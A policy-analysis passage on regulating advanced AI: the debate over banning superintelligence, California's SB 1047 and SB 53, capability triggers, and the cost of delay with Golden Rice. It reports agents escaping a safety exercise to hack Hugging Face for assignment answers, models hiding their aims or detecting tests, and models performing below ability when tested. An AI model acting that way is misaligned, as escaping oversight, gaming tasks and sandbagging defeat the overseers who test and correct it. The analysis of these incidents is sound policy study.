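Tegmark accepts that societies have usually learned from their mistakes how to control technology. After many people died in car crashes, for example, governments required seat belts and set speed limits. He is content with this approach for most AI, including self-driving cars and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. But technology keeps growing more powerful, and he argues that beyond some level of power even one mistake is unacceptable. He considers hydrogen bombs already beyond that level. Nobody may buy one, and Tegmark could not start plutonium research in his laboratory even if he promised to be careful. He thinks superintelligence is even further beyond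 it, because about 3 million Americans might survive the worst nuclear war, whereas machines that people could not control might kill everyone.

Ball conceded part of this. The usual remedy for a harmful product in the United States is a lawsuit, but if an AI model helped someone cause a pandemic, the damages might reach $100 trillion. The victims would bankrupt the developer and still recover only a small fraction of their losses. Ball still disputed how likely such disasters were, and whether anyone could write good rules without experience of the technology. He expected safety standards to emerge gradually over a decade or more. Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, and Ball answered, "maybe, yes".

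Ball's answer is hard to defend if the first superintelligence has a realistic chance of being uncontrollable, because the experience he wants to learn from would then be the catastrophe itself. He does revise his views in response to new evidence, as he did about narrower AI laws in California, but that works only when there is some warning of the danger.

When Liron Shapira, who chaired the debate, asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe of this kind, Ball said 0.01%. He later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he did not take the concept seriously. Early action could still be worthwhile at 0.01%, since one chance in 10,000 of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. If acting early were ten percentage points more likely to prevent the catastrophe than acting late, it would be worthwhile, by the inequality in the first section,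 as long as it did less harm than about 80,000 deaths. A rule that blocked only a few reckless experiments might do less harm than that, but a ban that held back medicine for years would probably do more. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, could not see any argument that would bring his own estimate below 1%, at which the limit would be about 8 million deaths.

Tegmark's argument therefore shows that lawsuits and experience are not enough for some technologies. It does not show how broad a restriction should be, which depends on the probability of harm and on what people would lose.

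### Monitoring while training is still conspicuous

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues for haste for a different reason, which is that governments can monitor the development of superintelligence only while training needs vast computing power. The enormous data centres that developers need today are hard to hide. If better algorithms and cheaper chips let a small company do the same training in an ordinary building, inspectors might never find it. On his argument, late action would become less effective every year. Computing power is therefore the only resource that ControlAI's draft would require the home secretary to regulate. Designated suppliers would have to record who used it and, as far as they knew, for what.

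The trend that worries Miotti would also weaken the ban he wants, because the ban would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters of chips. Aguirre concedes that his own proposed cap has the same problem. Miotti's argument is therefore better support for a ban that delays superintelligence than for a permanent one.

Supporters of a ban try to extend that time by restricting research as well. Both bills cover automated AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, proposes halting dangerous advances while people go on using current AI safely. But research is much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre.

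The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan objected in an exchange with Miotti that it makes little sense to ban something that does not exist. This is wrong as a general rule, since many countries banned human cloning before anyone could do it. A stronger objection is that the banned act would be harder to define. A legislator could describe reproductive cloning as one physical act, placing a cloned embryo in a womb, but nothing so distinct separates building a superintelligence from training the next chatbot. A developer might cross the line without knowing it, and a court might be unable to tell afterwards which training run had crossed it.

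### The ban on blinding lasers

Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, part of the United Nations convention on certain conventional weapons. The protocol came into force in 1998 and prohibits states from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies never adopted such lasers as a regular weapon.

Governments adopted the protocol in October 1995, after the weapons existed but before they had caused widespread harm. By that year a Chinese state company was selling the ZM-87, a portable laser that could injure eyes from kilometres away. The US Army had developed a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle, which the Pentagon cancelled the same month the protocol was adopted. Negotiators could inspect and describe the weapons. They acted at the first signs of danger, one of the four moments listed at the start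 of this report.

The weapon was also easy to give up. Soldiers already had many other ways to disable an enemy, and armies kept the lasers they valued most, those for measuring distance and guiding bombs. The protocol does not cover blindness that such lasers cause incidentally. Superintelligence would be much harder to give up. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A few violations of the laser protocol would also have been a tragedy for the victims but no threat to everyone else. The precedent shows that governments can agree to give up a cruel weapon of limited use before it spreads, but it is weak evidence that they would give up a technology they expect to decide who dominates the world.

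### Defining superintelligence in law

Ball mainly objected that any definition precise enough for a law would cover things people want. He imagined an AI system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, made decades of scientific progress in a few years, wrote better code than any human and sped up AI research. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark feared. Parts of his description already fit the models of late 2026.

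The American bill would probably make Ball's system illegal even if it did everything its users asked, because it would outperform people in most domains. The British definition would cover it only if it could overpower the state. That criterion is closer to the real danger but much harder to test, because examiners can give an AI system mathematics problems and legal cases but cannot let it try to overthrow the government.

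Ball predicted that legislators who could not define superintelligence would end up banning a particular generation of models, allowing GPT-6, for example, but banning GPT-7 as too frightening. Such a line would be clear, but it might have little to do with how dangerous the models were.

He also worried that a ban could concentrate power. To find out whether a superintelligence is safe, he argued, scientists have to build at least large parts of one and study it under tight constraints. If a ban allowed only an officially approved group to do this, that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, perhaps as part of a global cartel of governments. People who fear a superintelligence controlled by a company have good reason to fear this monopoly too.

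ControlAI's draft avoids a state monopoly by applying the prohibition to the government itself. But then nobody in Britain could lawfully build the systems that might show superintelligence to be safe. The 2025 statement has the same problem, so the prohibition it calls for might never end. To avoid this, researchers would have to learn enough from weaker systems, much as the safety rules after Asilomar let biologists learn from weakened bacteria. Tegmark would accept a long wait, saying people would be much better off building superintelligence safely in twenty years than sprinting to build it in three.

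### Precursors that today's models already have

Since nobody can test directly for superintelligence before it exists, both bills restrict its precursors. In November 2026 Del Schlangen argued in Reason that the American list would outlaw AI already in use. The list's first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another trait on the list. By the sponsors' own account, the bill would forbid the leading companies to possess systems they already have.

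The objection is sound. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of possible medical breakthroughs. But the ability to deceive people is also on the list, and almost any capable chatbot can do that if asked to bluff in a game. Read literally, the provision would take existing products off the market, which is far more than the pause its sponsors described. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer could go to prison without meaning to build anything illegal.

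Legislators could answer this by setting narrower thresholds. A law could name a specific level of capacity to automate research, such as training a better successor without human help in a standard test, instead of covering any such capacity. ControlAI's draft partly does this. It forbids work designed to make models materially better at hacking without human direction, but not possession of a model that can hack. Ministers could specify tests and scores as evidence of a material improvement. They would have to publish their reasons for thinking the required precautions were adequate and no stricter than the threat justified, and review those reasons at least every six months. Inspectors could also test a model without letting the developer watch, which would make it harder to train models to pass.

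Even so, the draft might stop most progress at the leading companies. An AI system that gets better at writing software usually gets better at breaking into it. The draft therefore requires developers to manage abilities that are likely to also improve the four skills, so a company that released a better programming assistant might have to persuade a court that it had not been reckless.

Narrow thresholds also encourage evasion. In 1994 the United States banned assault weapons partly by listing features such as bayonet mounts, and manufacturers removed those features and kept selling very similar rifles. An AI developer could likewise keep a model just below a test score. Lowering the threshold to prevent this would catch more harmless systems, while raising it would leave less time between the precursor and the danger. The dispute over mirror ribosomes involves the same trade-off, but a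 mirror ribosome either exists or doesn't, whereas AI skills improve gradually.

### Drug approval as a model

Tegmark replied to Ball that the law need not define superintelligence. He would regulate powerful AI like new drugs, which companies can sell only after they run trials, measure the benefits and side effects, and convince independent experts that the drugs do more good than harm. AI companies would have to show that their systems would not teach terrorists to make biological weapons, for example, and that people could keep the systems under control. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system and no longer a ban.

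As an example, Tegmark said that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The usual count for the United States is 17, so his figure is too high by a factor of thousands. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, mostly in Europe. The American count was low because the FDA had not approved the drug. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, insisted on better safety data and asked about reports of nerve damage before doctors had publicly linked the drug to birth defects. Most of the American mothers got the drug as trial samples from doctors, and others got it abroad.

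The true history supports Tegmark's proposal better than his own version does. As he argued, the United States did not need a rule against drugs that cause missing limbs. Thalidomide's manufacturer had to show that the drug was safe and could not satisfy a careful reviewer, so the country avoided a harm that nobody there had thought to define. The requirement that protected Americans was already in place before Congress strengthened the law in 1962.

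The drug approval model is harder to apply to AI. Doctors can stop a drug trial that goes wrong, but a trial of a superintelligence could itself cause the disaster. Approval before sale would also come too late if the danger arose during development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A regulator who examined only finished products would have had no part in preventing the breach.

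Nuclear power is a closer comparison, and Tegmark used it too. He said that before a company may start building a reactor, it must calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. The American bill would similarly require developers to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

But engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Ball made a similar point about aircraft. Regulators check that the turbine blades, for example, meet a known chemical standard, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody has an equivalent list of properties that make a general AI system safe. Until someone does, an honest regulator would have to refuse every system that might be superintelligent, and the licence would amount to a ban. Tegmark would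 probably be content with that, but he would have to admit that the regulator would still need a definition of superintelligence to decide which systems were powerful enough to refuse.

Ball's political objection is at least as serious. He argued that a regulator with power over all advanced AI would come under pressure to block models that threatened jobs or established businesses, and that those businesses would use the approval process as a "cudgel" against useful change. A law could prevent some of this by limiting the grounds for refusal to a short list, such as loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. Ball doubted that democratic politics would keep the list short. The American bill gives him some support, since Sanders justified it by citing dangers to democratic institutions and the financial system as well as the risk of a catastrophe. Licensing would also delay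 useful systems, as drug approval delays useful medicines.

### Whether a ban would still be early

In the 2025 debate, Tegmark thought it highly unlikely that anyone would build superintelligence that year, though he noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked of reaching it in a thousand days. On 5 November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic, a leading developer. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research.

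The estimate shows that AI is already speeding up AI research, which both bills treat as a step towards superintelligence. It does not show that AI can direct research without people, because well-specified tasks have clear goals and results that are easy to check. Nor does it give a date for superintelligence. Legislators can no longer act before AI starts speeding up AI research, but a ban passed now would still come before superintelligence, at the same stage of development as when the blinding-laser protocol was negotiated or a little earlier.

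Faster progress may also leave lawmakers less time to act. If a law takes two years to pass and enforce, and progress continues at the doubled pace, developers will advance as far in that time as they once would have in four years. The day after METR's assessment came out, Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He later said that a "skinny bill" on that alone might attract Republican votes in the new Congress. Such a bill could pass sooner and would restrict less of the industry. But it would need better drafting than S. 5493, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

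On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Under their plan, the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The American bill would instead forbid AI from surpassing people in most domains.

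They suggested perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anyone with access to a model can calculate it, so it is far easier to apply than a phrase like "most domains or tasks". But Anthropic objected four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If so, a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

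Companies could adopt voluntary limits much faster than Congress could pass a law, but they might not keep to them. Sanders's office points out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each said they would stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and says none has taken meaningful steps to do so. Some biologists ignored the recombinant DNA rules once they were racing to make insulin, and the AI companies have far more money at stake.

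## California's two AI safety bills and the case for waiting for evidence

On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Exactly a year later he signed another, SB 53. Unlike the bills in London and Washington, neither proposed to ban superintelligence. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both to prevent the same kinds of catastrophe, so comparing them can show what a government gains and loses by waiting a year for evidence.

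### What each bill required

Both bills covered "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, and set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training, ten times the level at which the American superintelligence bill would pause work. The provisions below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the text of the later law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

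| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Developers of models above the line that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above the line, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million |
| Before training | Secure the model, be able to shut it down fully, adopt a safety protocol | No specific duties |
| Before release | Test the model, and do not release it if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a summary of the risk assessments |
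| Outside checks | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No audit, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have forbidden developers from taking unreasonable risks, whereas SB 53 mostly makes them publish how they handle risk. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks, or punish employees who assess those risks if they report a serious danger. But if a company reported that its new model was very dangerous, it could still release the model under SB 53 unless its own framework prohibited that.

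The fines also differ greatly. Under SB 1047, a developer could have been fined about 10% of a model's training cost for a first violation that injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat. That would have been about $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered, which would have cost $100 million to train, and about $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion. SB 53's maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

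### What the governor and his experts said about timing

Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He also objected that SB 1047 regulated models based on their size, although small specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether anyone used a model in a risky setting.

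In a California State Senate press release, Wiener complained that the governor had called the risks urgent in his veto message and then asked everyone to move with caution. Wiener said the veto left AI companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

The objection about size was reasonable, but waiting a year did not resolve it, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Newsom had also called adaptability critical, yet the threshold in the law he signed is harder to update than the one in the bill he vetoed. SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the threshold every year by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology only recommends changes, and the legislature has to pass them.

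After the veto, three experts whom Newsom had asked for advice, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, led a study of what California should do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It argued that evidence includes simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode, it pointed out, to predict that it would do terrible damage. The report did not ask for anything like the randomised trials of medicine, on the grounds that the science of testing AI was too immature.

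Bommasani and colleagues also argued that early choices last, citing technical decisions by the internet's designers that persisted after the risks became apparent. They concluded that governments should build in safety early, while designs can still change.

*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) called the study a roadmap for regulating AI "prudently and proactively". The three experts welcomed the law as a move towards their principle of "trust but verify", according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The law does much more for trust than for verification. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but legislators removed this requirement.

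### Why Dean Ball opposed one bill and backed the other

Dean Ball, who later debated Max Tegmark on banning superintelligence, was one of SB 1047's best-known critics. In April 2024 he called its scenarios "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law", in an email printed in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). He made a fuller case in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, where he argued that waiting would be disastrous only if three things were all true:

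- New models would jump from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
- Those models would be out of control. Their developers might publish them for anyone to download, either at once or soon after a rival, or a company might guard a private model badly, or a malicious group might build its own.
- Governments would remain indifferent while this happened, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

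Ball found the first fairly believable and the others unlikely. Companies that keep their models private can watch for misuse and cut off the user. The federal government had imposed sweeping controls within weeks during the pandemic, and it could seize an AI company's computers under existing emergency law. He also thought that a later law could target real dangers, and that Washington was a better place to write it than Sacramento.

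Disaster is less likely because it requires all three conditions, but the second can come about in any of four ways, which makes it more likely than it looks. If each way had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If the three conditions were also independent, with a 50% chance for the first and 25% for the third, the chance of all three would be about 4%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Ball needed to say more than "unlikely", because a 4% chance of a catastrophe that only an early law could prevent would justify a law with modest burdens.

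Events since then have weakened the second part of his argument. OpenAI was slow to notice when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In his debate with Tegmark on The Cognitive Revolution, Ball said he suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. He may be right, but OpenAI's agents did damage without being released.

The third part requires too little of governments, because they can care about a danger and still act slowly. Newsom agreed in 2024 that California had to act but took another year to sign a weaker law. When he signed it, his office was still complaining that Washington had failed to pass a comprehensive one. Governments might well move faster if they saw a clear emergency, as Ball expects, but Britain's lockdown shows how much a week's delay can matter even then.

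Ball wanted the potential for catastrophe to be demonstrated more clearly, but he did not say he would oppose regulation until people died. He wrote that he would not necessarily be shocked if such a demonstration came soon. He did not specify in the essay what demonstration would be enough. He was impressed by the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI released a preview of the first, o1, on 12 September 2024, seventeen days before the veto. By the time the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him in September 2025, Ball supported SB 53.

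Ball deserves credit for this, since few people in the debate have changed their position because of new evidence. But the bill had also changed, so his shift is not a clean test of waiting for evidence. Within days of the veto, he told the Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry". He might have supported a bill like SB 53 in 2024 if Wiener had offered one.

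Even in 2025 he thought governments could "do small things now" but should not take big steps. He told Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules shape later ones and are hard to undo. His example was open models, which anyone can download and run. They might stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, or they might be a terrible idea, and a law passed now could make the wrong choice. He also feared that lawmakers would focus on rogue AI when concentrated power was the worse problem, and that they would regulate models by computing power when they should regulate companies.

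Bommasani and colleagues used the same fact, that early choices last, to argue for acting early. Both sides have a point, because technologies and laws can both become entrenched. A bad reporting rule is fairly easy to repeal, but a licensing agency is harder to abolish because its staff, its allies and the companies that benefit from keeping rivals out have reason to defend it. Ball's worry therefore applies much more to SB 1047, which would have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, than to SB 53.

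Ball is not relaxed about AI either. He told 80,000 Hours, which produces Wiblin's podcast, that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was at least 80%. He has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The job gives him an interest in how governments regulate OpenAI, but he took his positions on both bills before the announcement.

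### What California learned by waiting

By mid-2025 there was far more evidence about dangerous abilities than there had been at the time of the veto. Bommasani and colleagues collected examples:

- OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in a test.
- In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.
- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.
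- Researchers found more cases of models that appeared to share their developers' aims while pursuing others, and of models that could tell when someone was testing them.

Most of this evidence came from the companies' own reports, which no American law required them to publish. Waiting therefore produced useful evidence only because the companies chose to disclose it. SB 53 now requires them to continue. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. SB 1047 did not require any reports this often.

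Waiting also made it politically possible to pass a law. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that technology companies fought SB 53 more quietly than its predecessor, but called the bill "watered-down". The trade group TechNet still opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to a later California State Assembly analysis.

### What California lost

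The evidence of danger grew between the two bills, but SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047. If California had been waiting only to find out whether it needed strong rules, the findings of 2025 should have moved it closer to SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues judged the evidence still inconclusive, which is one defense of the weaker law. But a legislature giving in to the industry would have passed much the same law, and it is hard to tell how much the inconclusive evidence and the industry's influence each contributed.

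The delay itself seems to have done little harm. California laws normally take effect on the first of January after they are signed, so the state went without rules for all of 2025, but there was no known catastrophe that year that SB 1047 would have prevented. The lasting loss is the provisions that never came back: the shutdown capability, the audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

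The duties before training may have been the most important of these. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, David Janků argues that testing a model just before release comes too late. By then the dangerous model already exists, and somebody can steal or leak it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Developers can also miss abilities that emerge only when users add tools or further training, and researchers have removed a model's safety training for as little as $200. Janků wants governments to decide in advance which systems are too risky to develop. SB 1047 would not have gone that far, but it would have made developers take precautions before training.

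SB 1047's ban on risky uses would probably not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because it made an exception for training and reasonable evaluation, and the agents escaped during an evaluation. But the bill would have required OpenAI to have a way to shut the model down, and an outside auditor would have checked each year whether the company followed its own safety protocol. The audit might have exposed the weakness in OpenAI's tests.

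SB 1047 would also have been better at recording such an event. It would have counted a model acting on its own as a reportable incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require that somebody has been hurt or that a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that injures nobody may not qualify. SB 53 therefore leaves out many near misses, which a government waiting for evidence needs to know about.

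### The evidence dilemma

California's problem is an example of what the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with 96 experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI abilities could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk. This is the dilemma Collingridge described, except that governments have less time to learn about the technology.

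In a 2025 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and many co-authors argued that policy should follow scientific evidence and also help produce it. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in a paper the same year that demands for evidence can become a way to delay action. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s had called for more research to avoid regulation. The three also pointed out that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because new and unfamiliar harms leave the least evidence.

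In practice the two sides recommend similar laws. Casper and his co-authors thought regulation should first aim to help people find and study the risks. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described SB 53 as a model for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Singer had been a lead writer of the governor's study, which discusses tobacco and oil companies that misrepresented what they knew, though it stresses that AI companies need not have the same motives. The comparison matters whatever their motives, because when companies hold most of the evidence, a government that waits for it depends on them to share it.

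In the model from the first section, disclosure rules are valuable because they raise q, the chance that waiting reveals whether a restriction is needed. In the example where late action works 75% of the time, waiting was the better choice only if q was above 56%. If disclosure raised q from 40% to 70%, the better choice would change from restricting early to waiting. But this works only because late action in that example is nearly as good as early action. If late action would fail, the main effect of better evidence would be that people learn sooner that it is too late to act.

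The sides still disagree about how much to demand in the meantime. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines. This is a good test for a chatbot that might help someone make a weapon, but it is less useful for loss of control, because search engines have never posed that risk and so provide no baseline for comparison.

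### Rules that wait for a trigger

An if-then commitment can avoid part of the dispute. People agree in advance that if a model shows a certain ability, its developer must adopt certain safeguards or stop. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away can accept such a rule because they don't expect it to require anything of developers for decades. President Ford's swine flu programme had no such condition.

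Several AI companies have made commitments of this kind. Anthropic promised stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In February 2025 it saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need these safeguards. In May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

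SB 53 gives these promises some legal force. A large developer has to describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. But the developer chooses the thresholds and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could raise a threshold that its model was about to reach.

A trigger also has to go off early enough to leave time to build the safeguards. If a measurable ability doubles every four months and the safeguards take a year to build, the ability will double three times in that year, so the trigger must be set at an eighth of the dangerous level. If developers test only every four months, they could miss one more doubling, so the trigger must be set at a sixteenth. If the ability starts doubling every two months, it will double six times while they build the safeguards,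 and the trigger must be set at one sixty-fourth even with continuous testing. A trigger set that low would catch many harmless models. Google tries to leave such a margin with its early-warning threshold, which it defined as a sign that a model might reach the critical level within a few months.

### Whether there will be a clear sign

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of task. He cited a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm lets everyone know that everyone else knows about the fire, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no event to do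 this for AI, since even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright guessed that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother achieved it two years later.

A trigger is an attempt to supply the missing warning by agreeing in advance what evidence will count as one. Nobody then has to convince a sceptical public that a particular test result is alarming. But the evidence still has to appear, and a model may perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested, in which case a trigger based on that test would not be activated.

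One remedy is to let forecasts set off the trigger as well as observations. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. This kind of trigger can work before there is a clear sign, but it depends on the company's own judgment, which outsiders cannot easily check. A less cautious company with the same rule could forecast slower progress to avoid meeting the threshold.

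### Whether anyone will act on it

Many people who worry about AI expect governments to do nothing serious until there is a "warning shot", a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl that kills people but leaves time to respond. Some even hope for one. Others think this is too pessimistic, because an AI that escaped control would threaten politicians too, so politicians who understood the danger would treat it like a possible war. They point out that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off. A sceptic can answer that most people change their minds about a danger after a vivid event, and seldom because of an abstract prediction.

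The California case partly supports the optimists. The state passed SB 53 without a disaster to prompt it, based on test results, company reports and expert argument. But these were enough only for a law that requires little of developers. The break-in at Hugging Face was more vivid and led British and American legislators to propose much stronger measures, but neither bill is likely to become law.

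The nuclear example also shows that governments can understand a danger and still fail to agree on what to do about it. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the details, and each built thousands of weapons. A trigger written into law would avoid some of that bargaining, because legislators would have settled the details in advance. SB 53 has no such trigger. If a developer reported that it had lost control of a model and someone had been hurt, the state would review the report and could pass it on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law would not automatically require the developer to stop.

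## The cost of delay for Golden Rice and for advanced AI

Opponents of early restriction often point to the people who die while a useful technology awaits approval. Nobody knows the number of such deaths for most technologies, but two economists have published an estimate for Golden Rice, a crop meant to prevent blindness and death among poor children.

### Twenty-one years to a permit

More than 125 million children under five get too little vitamin A. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that the deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. It also weakens the immune system, so children die of measles and other infections they might have survived.

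The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the grain. In January 2000 a team led by the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that it had added genes that restart production in the grain and turn it yellow. Greenpeace objected that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kg of the rice a day. The estimate assumed the child had no other source of vitamin A, and later versions of the rice contained up to 20 times as much beta-carotene as the first. A study with children suggested that half a cup of a later version would provide about 60% of the vitamin A that China recommends for a child of six to eight.

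The developers expected to have varieties ready for farmers by 2002. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial planting. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing the precautionary principle, and halted planting until the government could show that the rice was safe.

It is unclear whether farmers have resumed growing Golden Rice. *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026), from ISAAA, a group that promotes biotech crops, announced a successful pilot harvest in July, but the crop is high-zinc rice in the headline and Golden Rice in the summary. Researchers at Mapúa University have since studied what makes consumers willing to accept Golden Rice, according to ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026).

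### How two economists counted the loss

Wesseler and Zilberman measured the loss in India in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost, either to early death or to illness and disability. Vitamin A deficiency was costing India about 2.3 million DALYs a year. They calculated the effect of a ten-year delay as follows:

1. They took the pessimistic scenario from an earlier study, in which Golden Rice, once widely grown, would save about 204,000 DALYs a year, or 9% of the total.
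2. They assumed that farmers could have started planting it in 2002 and would have adopted it gradually.
3. They added up all the future savings, counting each year's savings 3% less than the previous year's. For a start in 2002, the total was 5.567 million DALYs.
4. They moved the start to 2012, which cut the total by 26%, to 4.142 million.

The difference is 1.425 million DALYs, which they report as about 1.4 million life years lost. Without the 3% discount, the difference would be 2.04 million. The loss would be roughly seven times as large under the earlier study's optimistic scenario.

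Wesseler and Zilberman describe these years as lost "over the past decade", which is slightly misleading because few people would have been eating the rice in the first years after 2002. Part of the loss therefore falls after 2012, when a crop introduced in 2002 would have been common but one introduced in 2012 would still have been rare.

In Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity*, Bjørn Lomborg wrote that about eight million children had died of vitamin A deficiency during the 12 years Golden Rice was delayed, and suggested that opponents of genetically modified food were partly responsible. His figure counts all the children who died of the deficiency, including any whom Golden Rice would not have saved.

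### Breeding problems and vitamin capsules

Technical problems caused part of the delay, along with opposition and regulation. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, and a better one did not appear until 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop in the Philippines, reported that its leading line yielded less than local varieties, and the institute had to switch to another line. Indian breeders who crossed Golden Rice with Swarna, a popular variety, got stunted plants with poor yields, which farmers would not have grown even if the law had allowed it.

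If breeders could not have produced a usable variety before 2010, regulation accounts for only two of the ten years, and the same calculation gives a loss of about 250,000 DALYs. But regulation caused some of the breeding delay. For example, regulators preferred plants without the antibiotic-resistance genes that scientists use as markers, and removing those genes takes time.

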